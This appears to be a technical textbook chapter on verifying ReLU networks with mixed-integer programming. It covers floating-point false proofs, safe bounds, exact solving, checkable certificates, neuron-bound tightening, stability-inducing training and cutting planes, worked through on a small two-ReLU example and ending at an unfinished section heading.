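The proof that the lower bound never exceeds the true minimum assumes exact arithmetic. Gurobi and GLPK normally compute in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Double precision, the usual format, keeps 53 binary digits, so rounding can change the result of one operation by about one part in 10¹⁶. Such errors usually do no harm, but they can grow when a calculation subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Solvers therefore allow tolerances much larger than a single rounding error. They accept a solution that violates a constraint slightly, and they treat a binary variable as an integer if it is close enough to 0 or 1.

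Rounding errors can lead the solver to report a counterexample that does not exist or to prove a false property. Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but there is no comparable check for a proof.

### False counterexamples

A careless choice of M could give a ReLU neuron bounds of −100,000 and 100,000. The constraint y ≤ u·a then forces y to 0 when a is exactly 0, but lets y reach 1 when a is 0.00001. A solver with an integrality tolerance of 0.00001 treats that value as 0, so it may accept an output of 1 from a ReLU whose input is negative.

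The same thing happens near a = 1. With a = 0.99999, the constraint y ≤ z − l·(1 − a) becomes y ≤ z + 1. If the two-ReLU program used these bounds instead of −2 and 2, the solver could accept y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 1 at the corner (1, 1), where the true outputs are 2 and 0. It would report a margin of −1.25, although the network's margin there is 0.25 and the property holds.

Running the network on (1, 1) exposes the error but leaves the property undecided. The lower bound is still valid despite the false incumbent, because a value of U that is too low can only lower L. The search might end with L = −1.25, which is too low to prove the property. With the correct bounds of −2 and 2, the same tolerance changes each ReLU's output by at most 0.00002, so tight neuron bounds also protect against false counterexamples.

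### False proofs

The weak duality formula is valid only if it includes the part of the objective that the weighted constraints leave over. A floating-point solver may treat a very small leftover as zero. Suppose the solver returns multipliers of 0.999999 and 0.5 at the root of the two-ReLU problem, instead of 1 and 0.5. The leftover coefficient of y₁ is then −0.000001. Ignoring it gives a bound of −0.249998, slightly above the relaxation's true minimum of −0.25. The error does not matter here, but if the true minimum were just below zero, an error of this size could make the bound positive.

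Discarding a subproblem by mistake can do far more damage. If the constant in the example is 1.75 instead of 2.25, the minimum is −0.25 and the property is false. Suppose the solver splits the first ReLU and, because of rounding, wrongly finds that the active child contains no inputs. Unless it has already evaluated (1, 1), it will finish the inactive child and report a proven minimum of 0.75 at (1, −1). Running the network on (1, −1) gives exactly 0.75, so this check does not reveal the error. In the feasibility formulation, the whole proof consists of claims that subproblems are empty.

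Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, note that rounding errors can cause wrong answers even when all the coefficients and solution values are small integers, and give an example on which many leading solvers failed. The verifier can also introduce an error before the solver starts, by rounding a neuron's upper bound down and so excluding valid inputs.

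### False proofs found in tests

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs by MIPVerify running on Gurobi. They used 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images and small convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier could barely prove robustness, then searched the box for an image that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch. They tested each image with five ways of computing the convolutions, and found a counterexample to a claimed proof in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.

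This rate does not estimate how often ordinary proofs are wrong, because the images were chosen for having a barely positive minimum margin. The number of failures also depended on how the network was run. One fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks whose behaviour depends on rounding. MIPVerify gave false proofs for these networks with Gurobi, GLPK and CPLEX, another commercial solver. Zombori and colleagues also added hidden behaviour to the small convolutional MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported an adversarial error of 4.38%. Every test image then had a counterexample within ε = 0.1, so the correct adversarial error was 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%. Although these errors were more than small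 inaccuracies near a decision boundary, the networks were built to cause them, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same structure.

Since then, leading complete verifiers have relied more on bound propagation, whose arithmetic is easier to control than a commercial solver's. A careful implementation can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Some implementations did so by 2020, though Jia and Rinard noted that most certification methods ignored rounding. Later attacks exploit the difference between the full-precision network and the deployed one, and they work even against verifiers whose own calculations are sound.

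### The network as deployed

A mixed-integer program describes the network in real arithmetic, but a computer rounds when it runs the network, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ evaluated from left to right gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020. Different hardware may add the terms of a neuron's weighted sum in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order between runs. One set of trained weights can therefore define many slightly different functions.

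A verifier with higher precision models the real-arithmetic network more accurately, but it can still miss rounding errors in the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues conclude that a reliable proof must account for the number format and every order of operations the implementation might use.

One way to connect the two versions is to prove that the deployed margin differs from the real-arithmetic margin by at most some δ everywhere in the box. A valid lower bound greater than δ then proves the property for the deployed network. But δ depends on the implementation, so changing the convolution algorithm or moving to lower-precision hardware may require a new analysis.

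Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network so that its different implementations produce the same outputs. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact product is a multiple of s₀s₁, and so is every sum of products. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. This removes the discrepancy, but it requires training and verifying a quantised network, whose weights and activations are restricted to evenly spaced values.

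### A safety margin above zero

The simplest precaution is to accept a proof only if the reported bound exceeds a threshold such as 0.001. This requires no changes to the solver, though the search may have to run longer to reach the threshold.

A threshold filters out suspiciously small bounds but certifies nothing by itself. Jia and Rinard object that verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary has the same limitation. No single threshold suits every network, because multiplying all the final scores by 1,000 changes no predictions but multiplies the margin and its errors by about 1,000. The hardest case in which their search succeeded started from an image on which the deployed network had a margin of 0.00032. That figure applies to their networks and search method, so it isn't a safe threshold for others. A threshold also doesn't protect against a wrongly discarded subproblem, which caused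 an error of a full unit in the two-ReLU example.

Zombori and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack, which is to make tiny random changes to the weights before verification. They tested it on a classifier with about 4,800 ReLUs, where relative changes of up to 10⁻⁹ did not affect accuracy on the test images. The hidden behaviour disappeared in about half of the perturbed copies, and in one copy where it survived, the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They suggest certifying and deploying the perturbed copy, since the original may still contain the hidden behaviour. The defence takes little computation, but it does not guarantee protection from other numerical attacks.

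### Safe bounds

Neumaier and Shcherbina's method corrects the bound after the solver has found approximate multipliers. It evaluates the weak duality formula with directed rounding, which rounds each operation in the direction that keeps the bound valid. An implementation can use interval arithmetic, which stores each quantity as a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

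In the example with multipliers of 0.999999 and 0.5, the formula multiplies the leftover coefficient of −0.000001 by the upper limit of y₁, which is 2. This lowers the bound by 0.000002 to the correct −0.25. If the only known limit on y₁ were 100,000, the correction would be 0.1 and the bound would fall to about −0.35, which is still valid but much looser. For this reason, Neumaier and Shcherbina limit their guarantee to programs whose variables have proven bounds of reasonable size. In a verifier, those bounds come from the input box and the neuron bounds, which also need safe rounding.

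For one linear program, the correction takes little more than a multiplication by the constraint matrix. To make the overall bound safe, the solver must correct each subproblem's bound before using it to discard the subproblem. A user can't apply the formula to the final ObjBound, because it doesn't include the multipliers behind it. The solver must also check that its cuts are valid and that the subproblems it treats as empty really are. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook, Dash and colleagues, 2009) credits Neumaier and Shcherbina with safe methods for both. Keil and Jansson (2006), who compute rigorous bounds with related algorithms, report that more computation is needed as a linear program gets closer to infeasibility. Branching often produces such programs, so some checks may be slow.

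The formulas are also easy to get wrong. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in the 2004 paper that dozens of later papers had cited without reporting. They noticed them only because their own branch-and-bound program gave contradictory results. On a small investment problem with four variables, they compared the printed formula with the corrected one:

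| Problem | True minimum | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 14,666.67 | −30,333.34 | 14,526.39 |
| Objective with signs reversed | −18,000 | −3,022.57 | −18,962.81 |

In the first row, the printed formula gives a valid but very loose bound. In the second row, the formula's "safe" bound is far above the true minimum, so a verifier using it could produce a false proof. Guilbeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the bound directly with an interval arithmetic package, and warn that solvers use different sign conventions for their multipliers.

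A correct safe bound holds for the mixed-integer program in real arithmetic. The four-variable test does not measure how quickly safe bounds can be computed for a trained network or how tight they are. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that nobody had yet applied conservative or exact mixed-integer solvers to neural network verification.

### Exact rational solving

An exact solver stores numbers as fractions and does not round them. It can represent a trained network's weights without error, because every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. But the fractions can become very long during a calculation, and solving every relaxation this way can be slow.

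The exact version of SCIP therefore combines exact arithmetic with safe floating-point calculations. The search needs only a valid lower bound for each subproblem, even if that bound is slightly below the relaxation's minimum. Steffy and Wolter (2013, *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*) take approximate multipliers from a fast solver and adjust them until they satisfy the required equations and inequalities exactly. They reuse part of this work across the tree and report that the method is faster than solving a sequence of linear programs exactly.

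An exact solver certifies the program's true minimum if it finishes, and still gives a valid lower bound if it stops early. For these guarantees to hold for the network, the verifier must also compute the neuron bounds safely. Jia and Rinard doubted that exact solving would be fast enough for the many operations in a neural network. They also pointed out that the result would apply only to an exact implementation of the network, which no deep learning library they knew of provided.

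### Certificates that another program can check

A solver can also produce a certificate, a record that lets a separate program check the proof without relying on the solver. For branch and bound, the record lists the splits and the multipliers for every leaf. The checker confirms that the leaves cover the box and that each leaf's multipliers prove the claimed bound on that leaf.

Splitting the second ReLU gives the two-ReLU property a certificate with two leaves. In both leaves, the first ReLU's triangle relaxation implies y₁ − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 1.

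| Leaf | Constraints, with their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Second inactive, y₂ = 0 | 1 × triangle; 0.5 × (x₁ ≤ 1); 0.5 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y₁ ≤ 2 |
| Second active, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 1 × triangle; 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1); 0.5 × (y₂ − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0) | y₁ + 0.5y₂ ≤ 2 |

In each leaf, the sum proves that the margin is at least 0.25. However the solver found the multipliers, the checker only has to add fractions, confirm that the multipliers have the right signs, and check the neuron bounds that produced the triangle.

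In December 2025, Gokavarapu proposed certificates of this kind for ReLU networks, citing 2017 work by Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy on certificates for integer programs. One type proves that a linear inequality follows from the constraints, as in the table, and can certify a neuron bound, a cut or a leaf's lower bound. The other type proves that a subproblem is empty, using multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1/12. If the constraints have rational coefficients, a rational certificate exists for every inequality that follows from them and for every empty subproblem.

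The checker is simple, but the certificates may be large. For a subproblem with d variables, Gokavarapu proves that d + 1 non-zero multipliers are enough to show it is empty. The thirty-copy network has 60 inputs and 60 ReLU outputs, so one leaf would need at most 121 multipliers. Its finished tree has about 1.07 billion leaves, so the certificates could contain up to 130 billion multipliers in total. The proposal includes no experiments, and its worked examples have only one or two ReLUs. As with exact solving, the certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic, so a proof about the deployed network still needs a bound on that network's rounding errors.

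## Tighter neuron bounds and fewer binary variables

A verifier computes the neuron bounds l and u before the solver starts, and spending more time on them can save far more time in the search. Tighter bounds shrink the triangles of unstable ReLUs, which can raise the lower bound from the relaxation. They also let the verifier prove some ReLUs stable and remove their binary variables.

The two-ReLU example cannot show this as it stands, because interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of both ReLU inputs. Tjeng and colleagues note that this holds for the first layer of any network, since the inputs in a box vary independently. Suppose, then, that a second layer contains a third ReLU with the input

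z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.25.

This is −f, so the earlier bounds on f apply with their signs reversed. Every method gives l = −2.25, but the methods differ on u:

| Method | Upper limit u on z₃ | Height of the triangle at z₃ = 0 | Binary variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.563 | Needed |
| Linear program | 0.25 | 0.225 | Needed |
| Mixed-integer program | −0.25 | No triangle | Not needed |

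The linear program more than halves the triangle's height, and the exact program removes the ReLU from the search. Tighter limits on one neuron also tighten the limits on every later neuron that uses its output.

### Progressive tightening

Tighter methods take longer, but beyond a certain point a better bound changes nothing. Once u ≤ 0, the ReLU's output is 0 whatever the exact value of u. Tjeng and colleagues use this in a procedure they call progressive tightening. For each ReLU after the first layer, it works as follows:

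1. Compute u by interval arithmetic. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the ReLU is inactive.
2. Compute l in the same way. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the ReLU is active.
3. If the sign is still open, repeat both steps with linear programs, keeping the better of the old and new limits.

If the constant in z₃ were 3.25 instead of 2.25, interval arithmetic would give u = −0.25 and the procedure would stop at the first step. With a constant of 2.75, interval arithmetic would give u = 0.25, and the linear program would then settle the sign by giving u = −0.25. A verifier can also insert a method with an intermediate running time, such as bound propagation, between the two.

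Tjeng and colleagues tested three features of their verifier by removing one at a time. They used the small convolutional MNIST classifier trained for a good relaxed bound, with ε = 0.1. The table gives mean times per image in seconds.

| Feature removed | Neuron bounds | Main program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
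| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 |

Solvers and computers have improved since then, so the ratios are more informative than the times in seconds. Without progressive tightening, the verifier used linear programs from the start. This doubled the time needed to compute the neuron bounds but left the search unchanged, at an average of 1.91 nodes.

Without the restricted input domain, the verifier computes neuron bounds that hold for every possible image, instead of only for the box around one image. It can compute most of these bounds once and reuse them, so the time per image for neuron bounds fell (the table excludes the 3,593 seconds for the one-time computation). But the bounds were so loose that solving the main program took about 700 times as long, and the average number of nodes rose to 650.

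The last row uses a single M for each ReLU instead of separate values of l and u. Most of the extra time was spent computing the neuron bounds rather than solving the main program. The linear programs for later layers include the relaxed ReLUs of earlier layers, so a weaker relaxation of those ReLUs probably explains part of the increase.

### Exact programs for the early layers

A mixed-integer program can tighten a neuron bound further than a linear program can, but it has to include every layer before that neuron, so it becomes slow for neurons in deep layers. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) therefore use mixed-integer programs only on the early layers. Their verifier, RefineZono, uses linear programs on the next layers and a faster abstraction called a zonotope on the rest.

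A zonotope represents each neuron as a linear expression in shared unknowns between −1 and 1, which captures how neurons vary together. Each unstable ReLU adds a new unknown to cover the approximation error, and these errors build up with depth.

In the paper's small example, the network has two inputs and the goal is to prove that its first output always exceeds its second. The zonotope alone shows that the first output is at least 1.65 and the second at most 3.6, which is not enough to prove this. Mixed-integer programs then raise the lower bounds of two neurons in the second layer from 0.5 and −1.5 to 1 and −1. This changes the output bounds to 1.75 and 3.5, which are still too loose. Linear programs for the final layer tighten them to 3.25 and 3, which completes the proof.

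On a larger network, labelled 9 × 200, RefineZono took 14 minutes to verify images on which the method of Tjeng and colleagues had not finished after several days.

RefineZono can use bounds from mixed-integer programs that have not been solved to completion. Singh and colleagues call this an anytime MILP relaxation. The solver gets a timeout and returns the best bounds it has found by then. If it stops while maximising z, the verifier can use the solver's upper bound as u, because z cannot exceed it.

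A stopped run can help even if it does not determine the sign of z. Suppose a neuron adds the ReLU terms from two independent copies of the two-ReLU network and subtracts 4.25, so that its true maximum is −0.25. The root relaxation gives u = 0.75. Splitting the second ReLU of one copy lowers u to 0.25 after three relaxations, and also splitting the second ReLU of the other copy lowers it to −0.25 after seven in total. If the solver stops after three, the neuron still needs a binary variable, but its triangle is 0.24 high instead of 0.64. If the solver stops before solving the root relaxation, it may have no useful bound, so the verifier should keep the earlier bound if it is tighter.

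Singh and colleagues also choose how much solver time each neuron gets. They exclude neurons already known to be inactive and rank the others by the width of their bounds and the total size of their outgoing weights. A chosen share of each layer gets the full timeout. Another share gets a limit based on the average time the first group took, and the remaining neurons get no mixed-integer program.

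### Tightening bounds during the search

Each split rules out part of the input box, so the neuron bounds could become tighter in every subproblem. But most implementations keep the bounds they computed at the start, because recomputing them takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable ReLUs, where a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

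The paper's faster method, relaxed clipping, uses linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced. Some come from the splits, and another comes from the margin, since a counterexample can exist only where the linear lower bound on the margin is zero or less. The method shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all inputs that satisfy an inequality. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons over this smaller box, which took 0.3 seconds in the same example.

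For the two-ReLU network, the root relaxation gave f ≥ 0.75 − 0.75x₁ − 0.25x₂. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ ≥ 0.75.

Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ must be at least 2/3. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be at least 0. In the box that remains, the first ReLU's input is at least 2/3, so this ReLU is stable. The second ReLU's input now lies between −1/3 and 1 instead of between −2 and 2. The new relaxation gives

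f ≥ 2.125 − 1.375x₁ − 0.625x₂,

whose minimum over the smaller box is 0.125, at (1, 1). This proves the property without a single split.

It does not prove that the margin is at least 0.125 everywhere, because outside the smaller box the margin is only known to be positive. To certify a minimum margin t, the verifier would have to clip with t instead of 0.

Complete clipping is slower but tighter, because it keeps the inequality itself instead of replacing it with a box. It gives the inequality a multiplier β ≥ 0 and applies weak duality. The resulting bound is piecewise linear in β, so the method can find its exact maximum by sorting the points where the slope changes. For the first ReLU's input in the example, the lower bound is

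0.75β − |1 − 0.75β| − |1 − 0.25β|.

The bound's slope changes at β = 4/3, where the bound is 1/3, and at β = 4, where it reaches its maximum of 1. The smaller box gave only 2/3. With several inequalities, the method improves one multiplier at a time, and the bound is valid at every stage.

In the paper's comparison, a round of complete clipping on a GPU took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi's dual simplex method, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds. Their mean errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively. Clipping also detects some empty subproblems that bound propagation alone would miss, since an inequality that fails everywhere in the box rules out the whole subproblem. It reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

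### An encoding with fewer binary variables

Tighter bounds remove binary variables only by making ReLUs stable. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) claim in *SART* that their sign-absolute reformulation needs fewer binary variables even when the ReLUs remain unstable. It writes ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2 and uses the sign of each ReLU's weight in the objective.

Suppose the program minimises a network output to which a ReLU in the last hidden layer, y = max(0, z), contributes with a positive weight. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z are then sufficient, because minimising the output pushes y down to max(0, z). If the weight is negative, minimising pushes y up, and the program needs a binary variable to keep y at max(0, z). For a maximisation, the signs are reversed. ReLUs in earlier layers keep their binary variables in both cases.

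A verifier that computes both the minimum and the maximum of an output therefore needs one binary variable for each ReLU in the last hidden layer across the two programs, instead of two, which is the 50% reduction claimed in the paper. For the minimum alone, the encoding can remove anywhere from none to all of that layer's binary variables. In the two-ReLU network, both weights are negative, so minimising f still takes two binary variables and maximising it takes none. Robustness depends only on the minimum, so the new encoding does not help in this example.

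Xu, Zhang and Du also claim that no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables unless P = NP. This seems too strong, because halving the number of variables again could still leave a program that takes exponential time, and so would not by itself contradict P ≠ NP. Some special cases also allow far fewer binary variables. For a layer of 100 ReLUs with two inputs, 13 are enough to number all 5,051 possible regions.

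Their experiments show a modest gain. They compared the new encoding with a standard one on ten small fully connected networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. Timeouts fell from 371 to 345 out of 1,000. On problems that both encodings solved, the mean time fell by 10% to 34%, depending on the network. With timeouts included, it fell by 2% to 24%.

The larger improvements come from LayerABS, a verifier that combines the encoding with progressive tightening. It starts with bound propagation, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if the property is still undecided. It also treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. The encoding suits this task because each neuron needs both a lower and an upper bound.

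Of 600 problems across six MNIST networks, MIPVerify timed out on 187 and LayerABS on 98. LayerABS with the standard encoding timed out on 105, so the new encoding accounts for 7 of the 89 timeouts avoided and the rest of the verifier accounts for the other 82.

The comparison may even overstate the new encoding's advantage. The paper gives the standard encoding with a single M for each ReLU, although Tjeng and colleagues, whom it cites for the formula, use separate bounds l and u. If the experiments also used a single M, they do not show how much the new encoding improves on the stronger version with separate bounds.

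### Training for fewer unstable ReLUs

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks to have sparse weights and stable ReLUs. They report that sparsity alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and that stability then made verification 4 to 13 times faster. Their stability penalty adds −tanh(1 + l·u) to the training loss for each ReLU. The product l·u is negative for an unstable ReLU, so the penalty falls as the ReLU gets closer to stable.

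*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) compares this penalty with several others. Its networks approximate mathematical functions over a fixed box rather than classify inputs, and Gurobi then minimises each network's output. The table shows results at one penalty strength (0.001) for networks with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. The unstable ReLUs and solving times are for the hardest of three two-input functions, and the errors are averages over all three.

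| Penalty during training | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time (s) | Test error relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | Over 1,800 | 1 |
| Size of the weights (L1) | 102 | 901 | 352 |
| Stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues | 122 | Over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Distance to stability | 83 | 36 | 1.34 |
| Width of the neuron bounds | 67 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 74 | 2.17 |
| Width and relaxation gap | 64 | 0.2 | 3.75 |

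The distance to stability is the smaller of −l and u, the amount one limit must move for the ReLU to become stable. The relaxation-gap penalty measures how far the linear relaxation falls below the network's true output at training points. On its own, this penalty almost eliminated the gap but left all 125 ReLUs unstable, so Gurobi still had to branch. Combining it with the width penalty addressed both the gap and the unstable ReLUs.

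How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a tenth of the strength in the table, the combined penalty gave a test error 11% lower than no penalty, and the hardest function still took only 2.5 seconds to solve. At ten times the strength in the table, the width penalty alone raised the error to 11 times the baseline. The L1 result looks especially poor partly because the L1 penalty is a sum over all the weights while the others are averages, so the same setting has a much stronger effect.

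Some penalties also slow training. At the strength in the table, the width penalty multiplied the training time of the deepest networks by 1.7. The relaxation-gap penalty multiplied it by almost 10, because computing that penalty requires solving linear programs throughout training.

Tsay suggests that the penalty of Xiao and colleagues did poorly because its gradient is weak. With l = −2 and u = 2, for instance, tanh is so flat that the gradient with respect to l·u is about 1% of its maximum. Robustness boxes around single images are usually small, which keeps l·u closer to zero, where the gradient is much stronger. This may be why the same penalty worked well for classifiers, and why Tsay's ranking may not hold for them.

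All these penalties change the network, so they can help verify a network already in use only if its developer is willing to retrain it.

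## Cutting planes that tighten the relaxation

The two-ReLU network, f(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², already has exact neuron bounds, so its triangles cannot shrink further. The minimum of its relaxation is still −0.25, which is 0.5 below the network's minimum. A cutting plane, or cut, is an added inequality that can close this gap without a split.

The relaxation reaches −0.25 at x = (1, 1), with y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1. Consider the inequality

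y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

It is valid, meaning that no true solution violates it. If the second ReLU is inactive, y₂ is 0, and 1 − x₂ is at least 0. If the ReLU is active, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − x₂ because x₁ ≤ 1. The inequality is also useful, because at x₂ = 1 it forces y₂ down to 0 and so excludes the relaxed solution. With the triangle for y₁ and the cut for y₂,

f ≥ 2.25 − (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) − 0.5(1 − x₂) = 0.75 − 0.5x₁.

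The minimum is 0.25, at x₁ = 1, so one cut proves the property at the root. A valid cut that the relaxed solution already satisfied would have left the bound at −0.25.

### How general solvers generate cuts

A general solver finds cuts without knowing that the program describes a network. One of its main tools is mixed-integer rounding. Suppose that a is a whole number, s is at least 0, and the constraints imply a − s ≤ b. Let ⌊b⌋ be b rounded down and φ the fractional part of b. Then

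a − s/(1 − φ) ≤ ⌊b⌋.

If a is at most ⌊b⌋, the inequality clearly holds. If a exceeds ⌊b⌋ by some k ≥ 1, then s is at least k − φ, which is at least k(1 − φ), so the inequality still holds. It can fail when a is fractional, and the cut removes the solutions where it does.

This rule produces the cut above. Let s = (2a₂ + 1 − x₂ − y₂)/4, which is at least 0 because y₂ ≤ 2a₂ and x₂ ≤ 1. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the constraint y₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2(1 − a₂) implies a₂ − s ≤ 0.5. Rounding turns this into a₂ − 2s ≤ 0, and substituting s back gives y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

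It is hard to know which constraints to combine into a cut. A Gomory mixed-integer cut uses a combination that the simplex method has already computed. If a binary variable is fractional in the relaxed solution, the solver applies mixed-integer rounding to that variable's equation in the simplex tableau, and the resulting cut always excludes that solution. Before branching, solvers typically add a batch of cuts, solve the relaxation again, and repeat until the bound hardly rises. GLPK's options gmi_cuts and mir_cuts turn on Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts, respectively.

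### A family of cuts for one ReLU

A verifier can also use cuts designed for ReLUs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, found all the cuts that a single ReLU needs when its inputs lie in a box. Let z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b be the ReLU's input, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the largest and smallest values of wᵢxᵢ in the box. Every set I of inputs gives one inequality:

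y ≤ Σ (wᵢxᵢ − qᵢ(1 − a)) + a·(b + Σ pᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the others. When a = 1, the right-hand side is z with the inputs outside I replaced by their most favourable values, so it is at least z. When a = 0, it is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ − qᵢ, none of which is negative. The inequality is therefore valid in both cases.

For the two ReLUs of the example, the family has four members each:

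| Inputs in I | First ReLU | Second ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | y₁ ≤ 2a₁ | y₂ ≤ 2a₂ |
| x₁ | y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ | y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ |
| x₂ | y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ | y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ |
| Both | y₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁) | y₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − a₂) |

The first and last rows are the upper limits of the standard encoding, and the middle rows are new. Using the third row for both ReLUs gives f ≥ 2.25 − (1 + x₂) − 0.5(1 − x₂) = 0.75 − 0.5x₂, whose minimum is again 0.25.

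A ReLU with n inputs has 2ⁿ such sets. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 10²³⁶ inequalities, too many to write down, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none is redundant. But a solver needs only the inequalities that its current relaxed solution violates, and it can find the most violated one in a single pass over the inputs. Each input contributes either wᵢxᵢ − qᵢ(1 − a) or pᵢa to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I. These choices are independent, so taking the smaller contribution for every input gives the lowest upper bound on y.

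In the example, the relaxed solution has x = (1, 1), y₂ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5. x₁ would contribute 1.5 if it were in I and 0.5 if it were not, so it stays out. x₂ would contribute −0.5 in I and 0.5 outside it, so it goes in. The total is 0, so the relaxed solution violates the resulting inequality, y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, by 1.

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, the family describes one ReLU over a box as tightly as any linear constraints can. It can be much tighter than the triangle, which depends only on z and not on which inputs produced it. For example, if a neuron adds up 784 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and half of them are at 0.1 and half at −0.1, the true output is 0. The best cut forces the output to 0, but the triangle allows 39.2. In deeper layers, the box comes from the bounds on the previous layer's neurons. The cuts are still valid there, but they ignore how those neurons vary together.

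Anderson and colleagues tested the family of cuts with Gurobi 7.5.2 on one thread. They used two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each, 100 images per network, ε = 0.1 and a time limit of 1,800 seconds. One network was trained normally and the other with a penalty on the size of its weights. The table gives shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values.

| Formulation | Time, ordinary (s) | Gap, ordinary | Time, penalty (s) | Gap, penalty |
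|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding, no cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% | 1,646 | 21.5% |
| Standard encoding, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.0% | 435 | 1.8% |
| Exact description with extra variables | 890 | 1.3% | 1,120 | 3.0% |
| Standard encoding, ReLU cuts as needed | 174 | 0.5% | 9 | 0% |

Without cuts, every run on the first network reached the time limit, and a gap above 100% does not prove robustness. Gurobi's own cuts reduced the average gap to 6%, although 79 of the 100 runs still timed out. Cuts can therefore give a far better bound even when a run stops early.

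The third row uses an older exact description of each ReLU, which needs a separate copy of the ReLU's inputs. It is as tight as the cut family, but its number of variables grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers. The networks in this test were small, and newer versions of Gurobi may generate more of these cuts automatically.

### Cuts that involve several ReLUs

Adding the two cuts y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives a joint cut,

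y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.

This is enough to prove the property if the relaxation also contains y₁ ≤ 2. The two terms that f subtracts sum to y₁ + 0.5y₂ = 0.5(y₁ + y₂) + 0.5y₁, which is at most 2, so f ≥ 0.25. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) constructs a cut in the same way and certifies it by listing the multipliers of the two inequalities, both equal to 1. Such a sum cannot tighten a relaxation that already contains both inequalities, but it can replace them with a single constraint.

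The joint cut also avoids the exponential tree for the network made of n copies. With one cut per copy, no relaxed copy can subtract more than 2, so the root bound is 0.25 for every n. For thirty copies, thirty cuts replace a tree of about a billion leaves. Unlike a search for independent parts, the cuts still work if small weights connect the copies. Each cut becomes slightly looser, but the proof still holds as long as the total loss is less than 0.25.

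Other networks need cuts that do not follow from the single-ReLU family. Consider

h(x) = 2.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

on the same box. The sum of the three ReLUs is convex, so its maximum is at a corner. Its values at the four corners are 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the minimum of h is 0.25. At (0, 0), however, the single-ReLU cuts allow each output to be 1, which gives a bound of only −0.75. The joint cut y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 2 is valid and raises the bound to 0.25.

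Multi-neuron relaxations use such constraints on small groups of ReLUs in the same layer. Early versions passed the constraints to an LP solver. MN-BaB (Ferrari et al., 2022) handles them by bound propagation within branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) is a recent paper in this line of work.

### Making cuts affordable

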